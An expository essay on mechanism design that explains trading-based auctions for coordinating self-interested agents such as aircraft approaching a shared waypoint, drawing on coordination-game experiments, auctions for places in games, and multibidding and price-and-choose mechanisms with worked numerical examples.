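# Coordinating Self-Interested Agents through Trading-Based Auctions

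## Choosing one outcome when agents want different ones

In a trading-based auction, several parties who must share a single outcome but want different ones settle on one by paying one another. Such auctions belong to mechanism design, the part of economics and game theory that studies how rules and payments can lead self-interested parties to a good joint result. Air traffic is a clear example of such a disagreement.

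Several aircraft are flying towards the same waypoint, where their routes merge. Each can shift its estimated arrival time by speeding up or slowing down, but any two must pass the waypoint at least a set interval apart. Im, Fotiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction*, use this problem to test a mechanism they call TACo, the trading auction for consensus. Three aircraft can arrive in up to six orders and four in up to 24. In their version, a coordinator on the ground works out, for each order, the speed changes that keep the aircraft apart at the least total cost of delay. The aircraft then choose among the safe orders. An aircraft that is short of fuel or badly delayed wants an order that spares it further delay, and several may be in that position at once. They cannot negotiate in pairs because their radio system broadcasts every message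 to everyone. If they fail to agree on one order, two of them may plan for the same slot.

An agent is a person, firm or program that makes its own decisions. Here, the agents are the aircraft. Each safe order is an option, and the group must pick exactly one from a finite list. An agent's cost for an option is the burden that option puts on the agent (here mostly delay and fuel), measured on the agent's own scale. Each agent knows only its own costs.

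The setting is noncooperative, which in game theory means that the parties cannot make binding agreements, as Mäler explained in the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize. Each agent serves its own interest, and nobody can impose a settlement on the rest. Airlines fit this description fairly well. They have private costs and little wish to reveal them, and Im (2026), in *Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management*, makes it a design principle not to rely on airlines to follow imposed instructions.

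A trading mechanism still needs self-interested agents to follow the rules of the trade, because a promised payment is worthless if the payer can refuse to pay after getting the outcome it wanted. Im, Clarke and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight*, where they describe their agents as self-interested but "protocol-compliant".

Suppose the aircraft have arrived at an order and each expects the others to stick to it. An aircraft that tries to jump the queue will either break the minimum interval or have to change its speed by much more, so it typically does best by keeping its place. This is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. A different order could have been just as stable. Settling on one of several equilibria is the problem of equilibrium selection, which the definition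 of equilibrium does not solve. An equilibrium can also be collectively irrational; Mäler's examples include trade wars and excessive pollution.

### What payments add

A transfer is an amount of money, or of another asset, that one agent gives another as part of the agreement. In the waypoint case, the asset is carbon emission credits. Without transfers, the agents can only choose from the list, and any agent who dislikes the choice has to accept it. *Consensus Mechanisms* (Naim, 2004), a thesis on auctions, defines an outcome in the standard way, as a choice together with a transfer for each agent. A single arrival order can then form many possible agreements, one for each set of transfers, and some of these may suit everyone even if the order alone does not.

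The forum post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* has an extreme example. Alice and Bob must split a hundred tokens. Alice can cash a token for one cent and Bob can cash it for ten million dollars. An even split of the tokens leaves Alice with 50 cents and Bob with 500 million dollars. If Bob instead takes all the tokens and pays Alice anything between those two sums, both do better than under the even split. Transfers make the larger total available but don't determine how to divide it, and the discussion under the post did not settle how much Bob ought to pay. The post's author favoured an even division of the billion dollars, while one commenter thought a purely rational Alice could expect no more than a dollar, the most she could get by cashing every token herself.

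All this rests on an assumption, namely that value moves between agents at a constant rate. Write $C_{ij}$ for agent $i$'s cost under option $j$, and $t_i$ for the number of asset units it pays on balance (negative if it receives). Write $b_i$ for its asset valuation, which is how much one unit of the traded asset is worth to it in the units of its own costs. Its full cost is then

$$C_{ij} + b_i t_i .$$

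The constant rate is the fixed $b_i$: the hundredth credit is worth exactly as much to the agent as the first. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. The assumption allows a useful step. Dividing by $b_i$ expresses the agent's full cost in asset units, as $C_{ij}/b_i + t_i$, and in that form the costs of different agents can be added. If whatever one agent pays another receives, the $t_i$ sum to zero and drop out, and the group's total under option $j$ is

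$$\sum_i \frac{C_{ij}}{b_i},$$

whatever the payments are. Transfers move the burden around and leave its size alone. This is the sense in which, as the lecture notes *Mechanisms with Payments* remark, the assumption makes utilities comparable across agents.

This is a strong assumption. An agent down to its last few credits will probably value the next one more than it did when it had plenty, and an agent with too few credits cannot pay for an outcome, however much it wants it. The comparison also measures willingness to pay, which can differ a good deal from need. An agent that has credits to spare and values them little has a low $b_i$, so its costs are large in asset units and weigh heavily in the total.

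### Four yardsticks

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what the agents say or do into an option and a list of payments. Four properties are useful for comparing mechanisms.

A mechanism is *efficient* if it picks the option with the lowest total cost over all agents, in a stated common unit (or the highest total value, where the agents have values instead of costs). Leyton-Brown's lecture *Quasilinear Mechanisms; Groves Mechanism* defines efficiency by the agents' true valuations, not their declared ones, so a mechanism that picks the best option according to the agents' reports can still be inefficient. The lecture also gives a reason to care about efficiency even for someone indifferent to totals: if the choice is inefficient, some agents could pay others to switch to the efficient one so that everyone would prefer the change.

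A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if it gives no agent a reason to misstate its preferences. In the dominant-strategy version, telling the truth is best for an agent whatever the others do. In the Bayesian version, it is best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others and provided that they are truthful. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey written for that year's economics prize, credits the notion to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. It also explains that designers often settle for the Bayesian version because a condition that has to hold only on average is easier to meet.

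A mechanism is *individually rational* if it leaves no agent worse off than if that agent had stayed out. Leyton-Brown's lecture distinguishes two versions of this test. In the ex interim version, an agent knows its own valuation and averages over what the others' might be. The ex post version must hold in every case once all valuations are known. A mechanism can pass the first test and fail the second, in which case an agent may have good prospects when it joins but end up worse off than if it had stayed out. Both tests also require specifying what happens to an agent that stays out, which is harder than it sounds when all the agents share the same sky.

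Finally, a mechanism is *budget balanced* if the payments among the agents sum to zero. A weaker form allows the mechanism to collect more than it pays out, but never less. Aircraft trading credits among themselves have no outside source of credits to cover a deficit, and any surplus that leaves the group is a loss to the group. Designers want all four properties, but in general no mechanism can have them all. Hurwicz proved an early result of this kind in 1972.

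### Two agents and two options

Im and colleagues illustrate their auction with an example of two agents and two options, which is small enough to work through by hand and can also be used to compare the auction with other mechanisms. Agent 1 has a cost of 10 under option 1 and 4 under option 2, while agent 2 has costs of 7 and 9. One unit of the traded asset is worth 0.8 to agent 1 and 1.2 to agent 2. The lower half of the table shows each agent's costs divided by its own valuation of the asset.

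| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, own cost units | 10 | 4 |
| Agent 2, own cost units | 7 | 9 |
| Agent 1, asset units | 12.5 | 5 |
| Agent 2, asset units | 5.83 | 7.5 |
| Total, asset units | 18.33 | 12.5 |

Option 2 is efficient, with a total cost of 12.5 asset units against 18.33 for option 1, but agent 2 prefers option 1. Moving from option 1 to option 2 saves 7.5 units for agent 1 and costs agent 2 about 1.67, so agent 1 can compensate agent 2 and still gain. If agent 1 pays agent 2 3 units, agent 1's full cost under option 2 is 8, below its 12.5 under option 1, and agent 2's is 4.5, below its 5.83. Any payment between about 1.67 and 7.5 units leaves both better off than option 1 without payment.

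That range assumes that option 1 happens if the agents fail to agree. If a coin toss would decide instead, agent 1 expects a cost of 8.75 and agent 2 a cost of 6.67, and the range of payments both would accept for option 2 narrows to between 0.83 and 3.75. If option 2 would happen anyway, agent 1 has no need to pay, and agent 2 cannot buy a switch to option 1, because agent 1 would want at least 7.5 units for it and it is worth only 1.67 to agent 2. Option 2 is efficient in all three cases, but who pays, how much they pay, and the test of individual rationality all depend on the fallback.

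The unit used to add up costs also matters. Raw costs favour option 2 here too, with a total of 13 against 17 for option 1, but the two measures don't always agree. If agent 2 valued a unit of the asset at 0.2 instead of 1.2, its costs would be 35 asset units under option 1 and 45 under option 2. The totals for both agents would be 47.5 and 50, so option 1 would be efficient by that measure, although the raw costs would be unchanged. Agent 2 would then be willing to pay up to 10 units for option 1, more than the 7.5 that agent 1 would need as compensation.

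A majority vote is simpler, but it does not reliably select option 2, because each option gets one vote. The voting rule that Im and colleagues use for comparison breaks such ties at random, so the group ends up with the worse option half the time, and the expected total is 15.42 units, 2.92 above the minimum. An odd number of voters would not fix this, because a vote counts how many agents prefer an option and ignores how much each stands to lose. If a third agent had the same costs and valuation as agent 2, option 1 would win by two votes to one, although its total would be 24.17 against 20 for option 2.

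The natural fix is to have each agent report its costs in asset units and have the group choose the option with the lower reported total, but agent 2 can gain by lying. If both agents are truthful, they get option 2. If agent 2 reports 14 instead of 7.5 for option 2, the reported totals are 18.33 and 19, and option 1 wins. The lie lowers agent 2's cost by 1.67 units and raises agent 1's by 7.5. Agent 2 could get the same result by reporting its costs honestly but claiming that it values the asset at 0.2. If agent 1 expects such a lie, it has every reason to inflate its own figures too, and as long as reporting is free, neither agent has a reason to stop.

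Basing a payment on the reports discourages exaggeration, but it can tempt agents to understate instead. Suppose the agent whose preferred option wins must pay the other agent half of the advantage it claimed. If agent 1 truthfully claims 7.5 units, it pays 3.75. If it claims only 2, it still outbids a truthful agent 2 and pays 1, which is less than agent 2 loses by not getting its preferred option. The economist Paul Samuelson, quoted by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, similarly expected people to understate their interest in public goods such as clean air in order to pay less. Understating is risky because agent 1 does not know agent 2's figures. If it guesses too low and claims 1.5, option 1 wins, and the group bears 5.83 units of cost that an honest report would have avoided.

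## How coordination fails, and what auctioning the right to play changes

Agents who choose without any mechanism can miss a good joint outcome in two ways. They may want different equilibria, with each holding out for its own. They may also all want the same equilibrium but avoid it because each doubts that the others will play their part. An auction that removes this doubt may do very little to resolve a disagreement over which equilibrium to play.

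### Conflict over which equilibrium to play

The standard model of disagreement is a game called Battle of the Sexes. Two players each choose B or F without seeing the other's choice. Both want to match, but player 1 would rather match on B and player 2 on F. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses F |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
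| Player 1 chooses F | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, the players randomize. Player 1 will randomize only if B and F give the same expected payoff. If player 2 chooses B with probability $q$, player 1 expects $2q$ from B and $1-q$ from F, so $q$ must be 1/3. By the same reasoning for player 2, player 1 must choose F with probability 1/3. Each player therefore chooses their own favourite with probability 2/3. They match on B with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, match on F with the same probability, and fail to match with probability 5/9. Each player's expected payoff is 2/3, less than the 1 that the less favoured player gets from either matching outcome.

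This is the only equilibrium that treats both players alike, so it is a natural prediction for strangers who cannot tell whose turn it is to give way.

The two agents in the running example face much the same game if a mismatch hurts them both. Suppose each bears a cost of 20 asset units when they plan for different options. Agreeing on option 2 then saves 15 units for agent 1 and 12.5 for agent 2, while agreeing on option 1 saves 7.5 for agent 1 and 14.17 for agent 2. In the mixed equilibrium, agent 2 chooses option 1 two times in three, and agent 1 chooses option 2 slightly more than half the time. They choose different options 51% of the time, and their expected total cost is 28.4 units, far above the 18.33 they would bear by agreeing on option 1, the worse option. They agree more often on option 1 (31% of the time) than on the efficient option 2 (18%), because each agent's probabilities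 have to keep the *other* agent indifferent between the options. Agent 1's strong preference for option 2 therefore makes agent 2 choose option 1 more often.

Talking helps players coordinate. The economist Charness notes that in the game with payoffs 2 and 1, a one-way signal should make it easy to match, and the outcome depends on who gets to send it. The sender has no reason to lie, because they want the other player to believe the message only if it is true.

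Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, tested this in the laboratory with a one-shot game. Some pairs played without communicating. In others, either one player or both could first indicate which action they planned to take, with two-way messages lasting one round or three. Communication made equilibrium play significantly more frequent, and one-way messages worked best. There was more conflict when both players could send messages, although one round still helped and three helped more. Presumably the conflict remains unresolved when both players announce their favourite, and further rounds give one of them a chance to back down.

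A one-way message settles the disagreement in favour of whichever agent can send it. In the running example, if agent 2 could send the message, it would announce option 1, and agent 1 would do best to go along. Their choices would match, but the group would get the less efficient option.

### Doubt about what the others will do

The Stag Hunt has no such conflict. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) traces the game to Rousseau. Each of several hunters either joins a stag hunt or hunts rabbits alone. A hunter who chooses rabbits gets 1 whatever the others do. If everyone joins the stag hunt, each hunter gets 2, but if anyone stays away, those who joined get nothing. Everyone hunting the stag and everyone hunting rabbits are both equilibria, and all the hunters prefer the first.

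Joining is worthwhile only if a hunter thinks it more likely than not that *all* the others will join. With one partner who is 90% likely to turn up, hunting the stag is the better choice. With 14 such partners, each deciding independently, the chance that they all turn up is only 23%, so the hunter does better to go after rabbits. Economists call this strategic uncertainty, because the players know the rules and the payoffs and are unsure only about what the others will choose.

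Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a version with seven levels of effort. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort $x$ from 1 to 7, and each person's payoff in dollars was

$$0.2N - 0.1x + 0.6,$$

where $N$ was the lowest effort anyone in the group had chosen. Any effort above the minimum is wasted. Everyone choosing the same level is an equilibrium, which pays each person $1.30 at level 7 and $0.70 at level 1. Choosing 1 guarantees $0.70, while someone who chooses 7 when another person chooses 1 gets only $0.10. The players could not talk to each other. They learned the minimum after each round, and they usually played ten rounds.

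Crawford reports that 31% of the players in these large groups chose 7 at the start and only 2% chose 1. Effort then fell towards 1, the worst of the seven equilibria. When the same people later played in pairs, with a new partner every round, their efforts showed little or no trend.

A more forgiving game followed in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991). Groups of nine people chose from the same seven levels, but this time the payoff depended on the group's median effort $M$:

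$$0.1M - 0.05(M - x)^2 + 0.6 .$$

A player loses money by choosing an effort above or below the median. The seven equilibria pay the same as before, from $0.70 to $1.30, but the best one is much more robust, because the median stays at 7 even if up to four of the nine players choose a low effort. Even so, only 15% of the players chose 7 in the first round, and none of the six groups ended with a median of 7. Each group settled on its first-round median, and so did the groups that played two variants with different payoffs.

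Crawford compares these games to a faculty meeting that cannot start without a quorum. If everyone has to be present, people tired of waiting for colleagues arrive later and later, until they all expect a starting time that none of them likes. With a quorum of half the members, a few latecomers do little harm. But if the first meetings start late, later ones can too, because nobody gains by being the only one to arrive on time.

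### Auctioning places in the game

*Asset markets as an equilibrium selection mechanism* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1993) then added an auction before the median game. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, 18 people bid for nine places in the game. The auctioneer raised the price in steps while bidders held up cards to show they would still pay it. Anyone who dropped out could not return. If a price left exactly nine bidders, all nine got places at that price. If it left fewer, the auctioneer filled the remaining places at random from those who had just dropped out, and all nine players paid the previous price. The players learned the price before they chose their efforts.

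The price matters because a high one rules out profiting at low medians. A player earns the most at any given median by matching it, which makes the squared penalty zero and leaves a payoff of $0.6 + 0.1M$. This is $1.30 at a median of 7, $1.20 at 6, and $1.10 at 5. Someone who has paid $1.22 for a place therefore loses money at every median below 7, whatever effort they choose. If the median is 7, choosing 7 pays $1.30 and choosing 6 pays $1.25. So a price above $1.20 makes sense only for someone who expects a median of 7, and at a price above $1.25 even that person has to choose 7 to get the money back.

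All eight groups bid the price up to a level they could recoup only at the best equilibrium, and they converged to that equilibrium within three to five rounds. Players seldom bid more than their efforts allowed them to recoup, and never did after the first few rounds. None of the six groups without an auction had reached the best equilibrium, and talking was still forbidden when the auction was added.

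The auction left the players with little profit. At a price above $1.20, a player makes less than ten cents a round in the best equilibrium, whereas members of a group stuck at a median of 4 without an auction keep $1.00 each. The auction raised the combined earnings of the players and the seller, but the seller received much more than the increase. The payments do not sum to zero among the players because they go to the seller.

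### Reading the bids, or learning from play

Van Huyck and colleagues' results fit forward induction, the idea that players treat someone's earlier costly choice as evidence of what that person intends to do next. Suppose nine people have each paid $1.22. Each can reason that nobody would have paid that much without expecting a median of 7, and that anyone who expects a median of 7 will choose 7. The best reply is to choose 7 too. Paying the price signals that a bidder intends to choose 7, and it is more credible than saying so because a bidder who pays without that intention loses money.

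This explains why efforts matched the price, but not why the price rose so high. If everyone expects a median of 4, they bid the price up to $1.00, choose 4, and get exactly their money back. This is also an equilibrium, and it is equally consistent with forward induction. All seven effort levels can support an equilibrium of this kind.

Crawford and Broseta (1998), in *What Price Coordination?*, look for the missing part in how people learn. In a simplified form of the model that Crawford describes, player $i$'s effort in round $t$ is

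$$x_{it} = \beta\, y_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, x_{i,t-1} + \zeta_{it},$$

where $y_{t-1}$ is the minimum or median that the group saw in the last round. In other words, each player moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way from their own last effort towards the last group result, and then deviates from that by a personal amount $\zeta_{it}$. The deviations average out to zero across players, and they shrink as people learn to predict each other. They still have a lasting effect. Averaged over many groups, effort ends up near

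$$\alpha_0 + \mu\beta S .$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the average effort at the start and $S$ is the spread of the players' beliefs, summed over all rounds. The number $\mu$ measures where the group result tends to lie relative to the average player. It is zero for a median, since as many players err upwards as downwards. It is −1.74 for the minimum of 15 players, because one player's downward error lowers the minimum and the others' upward errors don't offset it.

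In the large minimum-effort groups, Crawford puts the starting average at 5.45 and $\beta$ at 0.25, and thinks $S$ is very unlikely to be below 10. If so, the predicted end point is at most 5.45 − 1.74 × 0.25 × 10 = 1.10, close to where the groups ended up. The median games have no drift, so the predicted end point is the starting average, which was 4.75 in the version that the auction experiment later used. The minimum-effort groups began with higher efforts than the median groups, so initial pessimism is a poor explanation for their collapse. The scatter in their choices lowered their efforts over time.

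The auction changes the drift by choosing who plays. If the nine most optimistic of 18 people win the places, their median is the fifth highest of all 18, or roughly the 75th percentile. Errors now push the result up on balance, and everyone adjusts towards it. Crawford and Broseta estimate that this upward drift accounts for roughly half of the improvement and forward induction for the other half. This split is a rough guide at best because it comes from fitting a model to one experimental design, but keeping pessimists out probably contributed a good part of the improvement alongside inference from bids.

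The model also implies that auctions work better when more people compete for the places, and less well when groups are larger or fewer low choices are enough to spoil the result. According to Crawford's summary, however, Kim's (1996) evolutionary account of the same data, *An Evolutionary Approach to Tacit Communication*, predicts efficient play for any number of players, even in games that depend on the minimum choice.

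### Overbidding and contagious doubt

*Bidding with money or action plans?* (Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia, 2016) later tested an auction with the minimum-effort game. The experiment was inspired by Russia's 2012 allocation of mobile spectrum, in which eight contestants sought four licences and the government wanted the winners to invest. In each of the experiment's 15 rounds, eight people bid for four places in a game with the 1990 payoffs, now counted in points, so that the best equilibrium yielded 130 points and the worst 70.

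The average minimum effort was 4.28 with the auction and 2.79 in groups of four that played without any selection, but with six groups in one condition and eight in the other, the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.09). About 28% of the auctioned games reached the best equilibrium, and 21% ended at the lowest possible minimum. These results are closer to what Crawford and Broseta's model would suggest than to Kim's prediction.

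The winners also overpaid. The average price was 112 points and the average payoff in the game was 91.47, so winners lost about 20 points a round on average. At that price, anyone who chooses an effort of 5 or less is certain to lose money, because they can get at most 110 points. Some winners evidently made such choices anyway, which hurt the others too. A winner who pays 112 and chooses 7 loses 62 points if one other person chooses 3, whereas in a median game with nine players that one person would have made no difference.

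Experience reduced the losses but did not end them. People who had already played 15 rounds under other rules paid an average of 103.02 to play a game that earned them 89.42. Sherstyuk and colleagues liken this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win the auction, but here the mistake is about how other people will behave. They leave open whether everyone would have learned to avoid such losses in a much longer run.

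Markets can also make coordination worse. Kogan, Kwasnica and Weber, in *Coordination in the Presence of Asset Markets*, had groups of three or six people play a minimum-effort game with four effort levels, in which the best equilibrium paid each person $2.00. Before each round, the players could trade four securities, one for each level, that paid out if that level was the group's minimum. The market lowered the average minimum from 3.66 to 1.84 in groups of three and from 2.44 to 1.10 in groups of six.

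Sabotage probably doesn't explain most of the fall in the minimum when players traded securities. A player who holds enough of the security for level 1 can profit by choosing 1. In the high-stakes version, each unit paid ten cents, and lowering the minimum from 4 to 1 cost a player 60 cents in the game. Sabotage was therefore profitable for a player who held at least seven more units of the level-1 security than of the level-4 security, and players' holdings were somewhat correlated with their choices. But in the low-stakes version, each unit paid only half a cent, so the same sabotage would have required a difference of more than 120 units, and only 54 units of each security were initially in circulation. The minimum was still well below the no-market level. It also fell by nearly as much in groups whose members traded securities tied to a different group's result and so had nothing to gain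 from sabotage.

Kogan and colleagues conclude that the market affected play mainly through prices and beliefs. When a security for a low minimum costs almost nothing, a player who is only slightly worried about the others has reason to buy it. Others then see its price rise and start to worry too. Players settled on a worse outcome with the market, but they became better at predicting each other, and at any given minimum, fewer of them wasted effort by choosing a higher level than they needed to.

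Kogan and colleagues' market differs from the 1993 auctions mostly in what pessimists can do. In an auction for places, they drop out, and everyone who remains has shown confidence by paying to play. In the market, pessimists could bet on failure and then play in the game.

### Dispelling doubt without selling places

If a bid is meant to show how someone will play, bidders could instead state that directly. Sherstyuk and colleagues also tried this, again with eight people and four places. Each person proposed an effort, the four highest proposals won, and the winners had to carry them out. In theory, competition for places pushes proposals up to the maximum of 7. If everyone proposes 1, each person has an even chance of a place worth 70, or 35 on average. Someone who proposes 2 instead is certain to get a place worth 60. Proposing one more than everyone else is better at every level up to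 6, where an even chance of 120 is worth less than a certain 110. In the experiment, the minimum effort averaged 6.97.

That result depends on holding winners to their proposals. When winners could revise their efforts after the selection, everyone still proposed 7 in every round, because anyone who proposed less would have had no chance of a place. The proposals were therefore no guide to people's actual effort. Two of the five groups went straight to the best equilibrium anyway, while effort in the other three was erratic and fell short of it. People who had already played the binding version did no better than beginners once the rules changed, perhaps because they had only learned how to win a place.

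In *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, Kuhle (2026) shows in theory how players could coordinate without payments or binding promises. Two hunters prepare for either stag or rabbits, get an imperfect look at each other's equipment, and set out only if neither calls the hunt off. They lose only time by calling it off. Suppose both usually prepare for rabbits, but one of them brings stag gear by mistake 5% of the time. The other can then bring stag gear every day and call off the hunt until the mistake happens.

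In one example, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt rabbits, a rabbit hunter whose partner is after stag gets 3, and each day of delay reduces the payoff by 1%. If the hunters can see each other's equipment perfectly, waiting for the stag is worth 3.36 and carrying on with rabbits is worth 2.05. Kuhle proves that with small mistakes of this kind, the hunters almost always end up with the stag if they can see well enough and delay reduces the payoff slowly enough. The proof relies on each hunter being able to veto the hunt. If either could force it to go ahead without a penalty, the rabbit equilibrium would return.

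### Why conflicts of interest remain

All of these methods address strategic uncertainty, but they do much less about conflicts of interest because they rely on everyone agreeing about which equilibrium is best. In the median game, a price of $1.22 points every player to the same effort level, but in Battle of the Sexes such a price would point the two players toward different equilibria.

Suppose both players have paid the same price to play the game with payoffs 2 and 1. If the price is between 2/3 and 1, neither can be expecting the mixed equilibrium, which pays only 2/3. They can infer that both expect to match, but not which outcome to choose, because either match would repay the price. If the price is above 1, each player can recover it only at their own favourite outcome. Each then has reason to think the other will insist on their favourite, and if both insist, they get nothing and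 lose what they paid.

Giving up a sure payoff to play can settle the conflict if only one player has that choice. If player 1 turns down a sure payoff of 1.5 to play, player 2 can infer that player 1 is aiming for 2 and give way. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, tested games in which one player had such an outside option and found only limited support for this reasoning. The option did change how people played, but part of the effect seems to have come from singling out one player, which made one equilibrium stand out. As with a one-way message, the result then depends on who has the option, not on the size of each player's stake.

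Selling places to the two agents in the running example would not resolve their disagreement, since agent 2 would receive none of the money. The agents would also learn nothing from the clock price, which would stay at zero because two agents don't have to outbid each other for two places. Selling places would not help aircraft approaching a waypoint either, because even the least optimistic pilot cannot opt out. Agents who all have to take part can still bid against each other, but on outcomes instead of places.

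## Bidding on the outcomes in a single round

Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2002), in *Choosing Wisely*, proposed the multibidding mechanism, an auction in which every agent bids on every option at the same time. A positive bid is an amount the agent will pay if that option wins, and a negative bid is compensation it asks for. Each agent's bids must sum to zero, so with two options, an agent that offers 3 units for one has to ask for 3 units if the other wins. The option with the highest total wins. Each agent pays its bid on that option or receives the compensation it asked for, and the agents split any surplus equally.

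Write $c_{ij}$ for $C_{ij}/b_i$, agent $i$'s cost under option $j$ in asset units. If agent $i$ bids $B_{ij}$ on option $j$, and all $n$ agents' bids on that option add up to $B_j$, then agent $i$'s full cost when option $j$ wins is

$$c_{ij} + B_{ij} - \frac{B_j}{n} .$$

The payments balance because the agents together pay $B_j$ and receive $B_j$ back. There is also never a deficit to cover, because each agent's bids sum to zero, so the totals for all the options sum to zero and the highest total cannot be negative.

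The zero-sum rule also makes exaggeration risky. An agent that asks for more compensation under one option must offer more for the others, and it has to pay if one of those wins.

### A limit on what each agent can lose

An agent that knows nothing about the others can still limit its cost. On each option, it bids its average cost over all the options minus its cost under that option. If we put this bid into the formula, the agent's cost under the winning option cancels out, leaving its average cost minus its share of the leftover money. The agent therefore never bears more than its average cost, whatever the others bid.

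In the running example, agent 1's costs of 12.5 and 5 average 8.75, so its safe bids are −3.75 on option 1 and 3.75 on option 2. Agent 2's costs average 6.67, and its safe bids are 0.83 and −0.83. Option 2 wins with a total of 2.92. Agent 1 pays 3.75 and gets 1.46 back, so it pays a net 2.29, which agent 2 receives. Their full costs are 7.29 and 5.21, each 1.46 below that agent's average.

If everyone bids this way, the group always picks the efficient option, because each option's total is the sum of the agents' average costs minus the total cost of that option. The option with the lowest cost therefore gets the highest total. But agents who know each other's costs can do better. If agent 1 offered only 1 unit for option 2, that option would still win, and agent 1's net payment would fall from 2.29 to 0.92.

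### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein assume that the agents know each other's preferences but the mechanism's designer does not. Under this assumption, every Nash equilibrium of the multibidding mechanism picks an efficient option. The assumption is plausible in some settings. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) point out that firms competing for a construction contract usually know each other's costs quite well, even though the government does not.

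To see why, suppose one option trails the winner. Any agent could move a little of its bid from the winner to the trailing option. The winner would still win, and the agent would pay less, because cutting its bid by one unit reduces its share of the leftover money by only $1/n$. If several options share the lead, the agent can cut its bids on the other leaders slightly more, so that its preferred one stays ahead. So in equilibrium all the options have equal totals, and since the totals sum to zero, each is zero.

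When every option ties, any agent can tip the result towards another option by adding a tiny amount to its bid. In equilibrium, no agent wants to do this, so if option $w$ wins, then for every agent $i$ and every option $j$,

$$c_{iw} + B_{iw} \le c_{ij} + B_{ij} .$$

Summing this inequality over the agents cancels the bids, because the bids on each option total zero. The winning option's total cost is therefore no higher than any other option's. Averaging the same inequality over the options shows that no agent's full cost exceeds its average cost across the options. Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein also proved that no group of agents can all gain by changing their bids together.

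Letting agents bid on every outcome isn't enough for this result. Bidders name a payment for each outcome in the menu auctions that Bernheim and Whinston studied, yet equilibria can be inefficient. Suppose option A is worth 8 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2, option B is worth 8 to agent 2 and nothing to agent 1, and option C is worth 6 to each. If agent 1 bids 8 on A, agent 2 bids 8 on B, and neither bids on C, then neither can gain by changing its bids alone, because it would have to bid more than 8 to get C, which is worth only 6 to it. The group therefore misses C, which is worth 12 in total. Under multibidding, the totals tie in equilibrium, so one agent can change the outcome with a tiny extra bid.

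*Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012) analyzes a similar auction, in which agents pay their bids on the winning public project. With $n$ bidders, the group gets at least $(1-e^{-n})/n$ of the greatest possible value in equilibrium. This worst-case share is 43% with two bidders but only 10% with ten.

### Agreement on the option, but not on the payment

All equilibria of the multibidding mechanism select the same option, but they differ in how much each agent pays. In the running example, the bids cancel when agent 1 offers $t$ for option 2 and agent 2 asks for the same amount. If option 1 won, agent 1 would receive $t$ and agent 2 would pay it. Agent 1 therefore accepts option 2 if $5 + t \le 12.5 - t$, which means $t$ is at most 3.75. Agent 2 accepts it if $7.5 - t \le 5.83 + t$, so $t$ must be at least 0.83.

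Any transfer from 0.83 to 3.75 units supports the efficient option. The range is the same with a coin-toss fallback, because each agent's average cost equals its expected cost from the toss.

This brings back some of the conflict in Battle of the Sexes, because the agents disagree about which equilibrium is best. Suppose agent 1 expects that paying 1 unit will be enough, but agent 2 demands 3. The bids on option 2 add up to −2, so option 1 wins. Agent 2 pays agent 1 a net 2 units, and they end up with full costs of 7.83 and 10.5. With option 2 and a transfer of 2 units, their full costs would have been 5.5 and 7.

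Ties are also a problem, because every option ties in equilibrium. Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein have each agent nominate an option as well as bid, and nominated options take priority in a tie. Ehlers (2005), in a paper also called *Choosing Wisely*, found that without the nominations, an equilibrium exists only in special cases, which don't include the running example. If a coin toss broke the tie, at least one agent would want to add a little to its bid to secure its preferred option. It would also want to add as little as possible, but there is no smallest amount it could add.

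Pérez-Castrillo and Quérou (2011), in *Smooth Multibidding Mechanisms*, deal with both problems by making the choice partly random. Bids still sum to zero for each agent, but option $j$ now wins with probability

$$\frac{\varepsilon + \max(B_j, 0)}{\sum_k \left(\varepsilon + \max(B_k, 0)\right)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. A slightly higher bid now makes an option only slightly more likely to win, so the group needs no rule for ties. For any given $\varepsilon$, there is only one equilibrium outcome, and it divides the gain over the agents' averages equally.

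In the running example, the equilibrium transfer is 2.29 units, the midpoint of the range. Agent 1 pays it if option 2 wins and receives it if option 1 wins. The inefficient option still wins about 4% of the time when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and about 0.4% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. The designer can make this risk as small as they like, but not zero. The agents still need to know each other's costs to find the equilibrium.

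### Setting prices in turn

Taking turns also removes the ambiguity about the payment. In *Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2024), one agent puts a positive or negative price on every option, and the prices must sum to zero. The other agent then chooses an option and pays the first agent that option's price.

Echenique and Núñez look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each agent's choice is the best one available at the point where it has to make it. Suppose the prices leave the second agent with a clear favourite. The first agent could then raise the price of that option slightly, lower the others, and still get the same choice at a higher price. Its best prices therefore leave the second agent indifferent between all the options. As the prices sum to zero, only one list of prices does this:

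$$p_j = \bar{c}_2 - c_{2j},$$

where $\bar{c}_2$ is the second agent's average cost. Whatever it picks, the second agent bears exactly that average. All the gain from a good choice goes to the first agent, which can shave a price slightly if the second agent would otherwise pick the wrong option. The equilibrium choice is therefore efficient.

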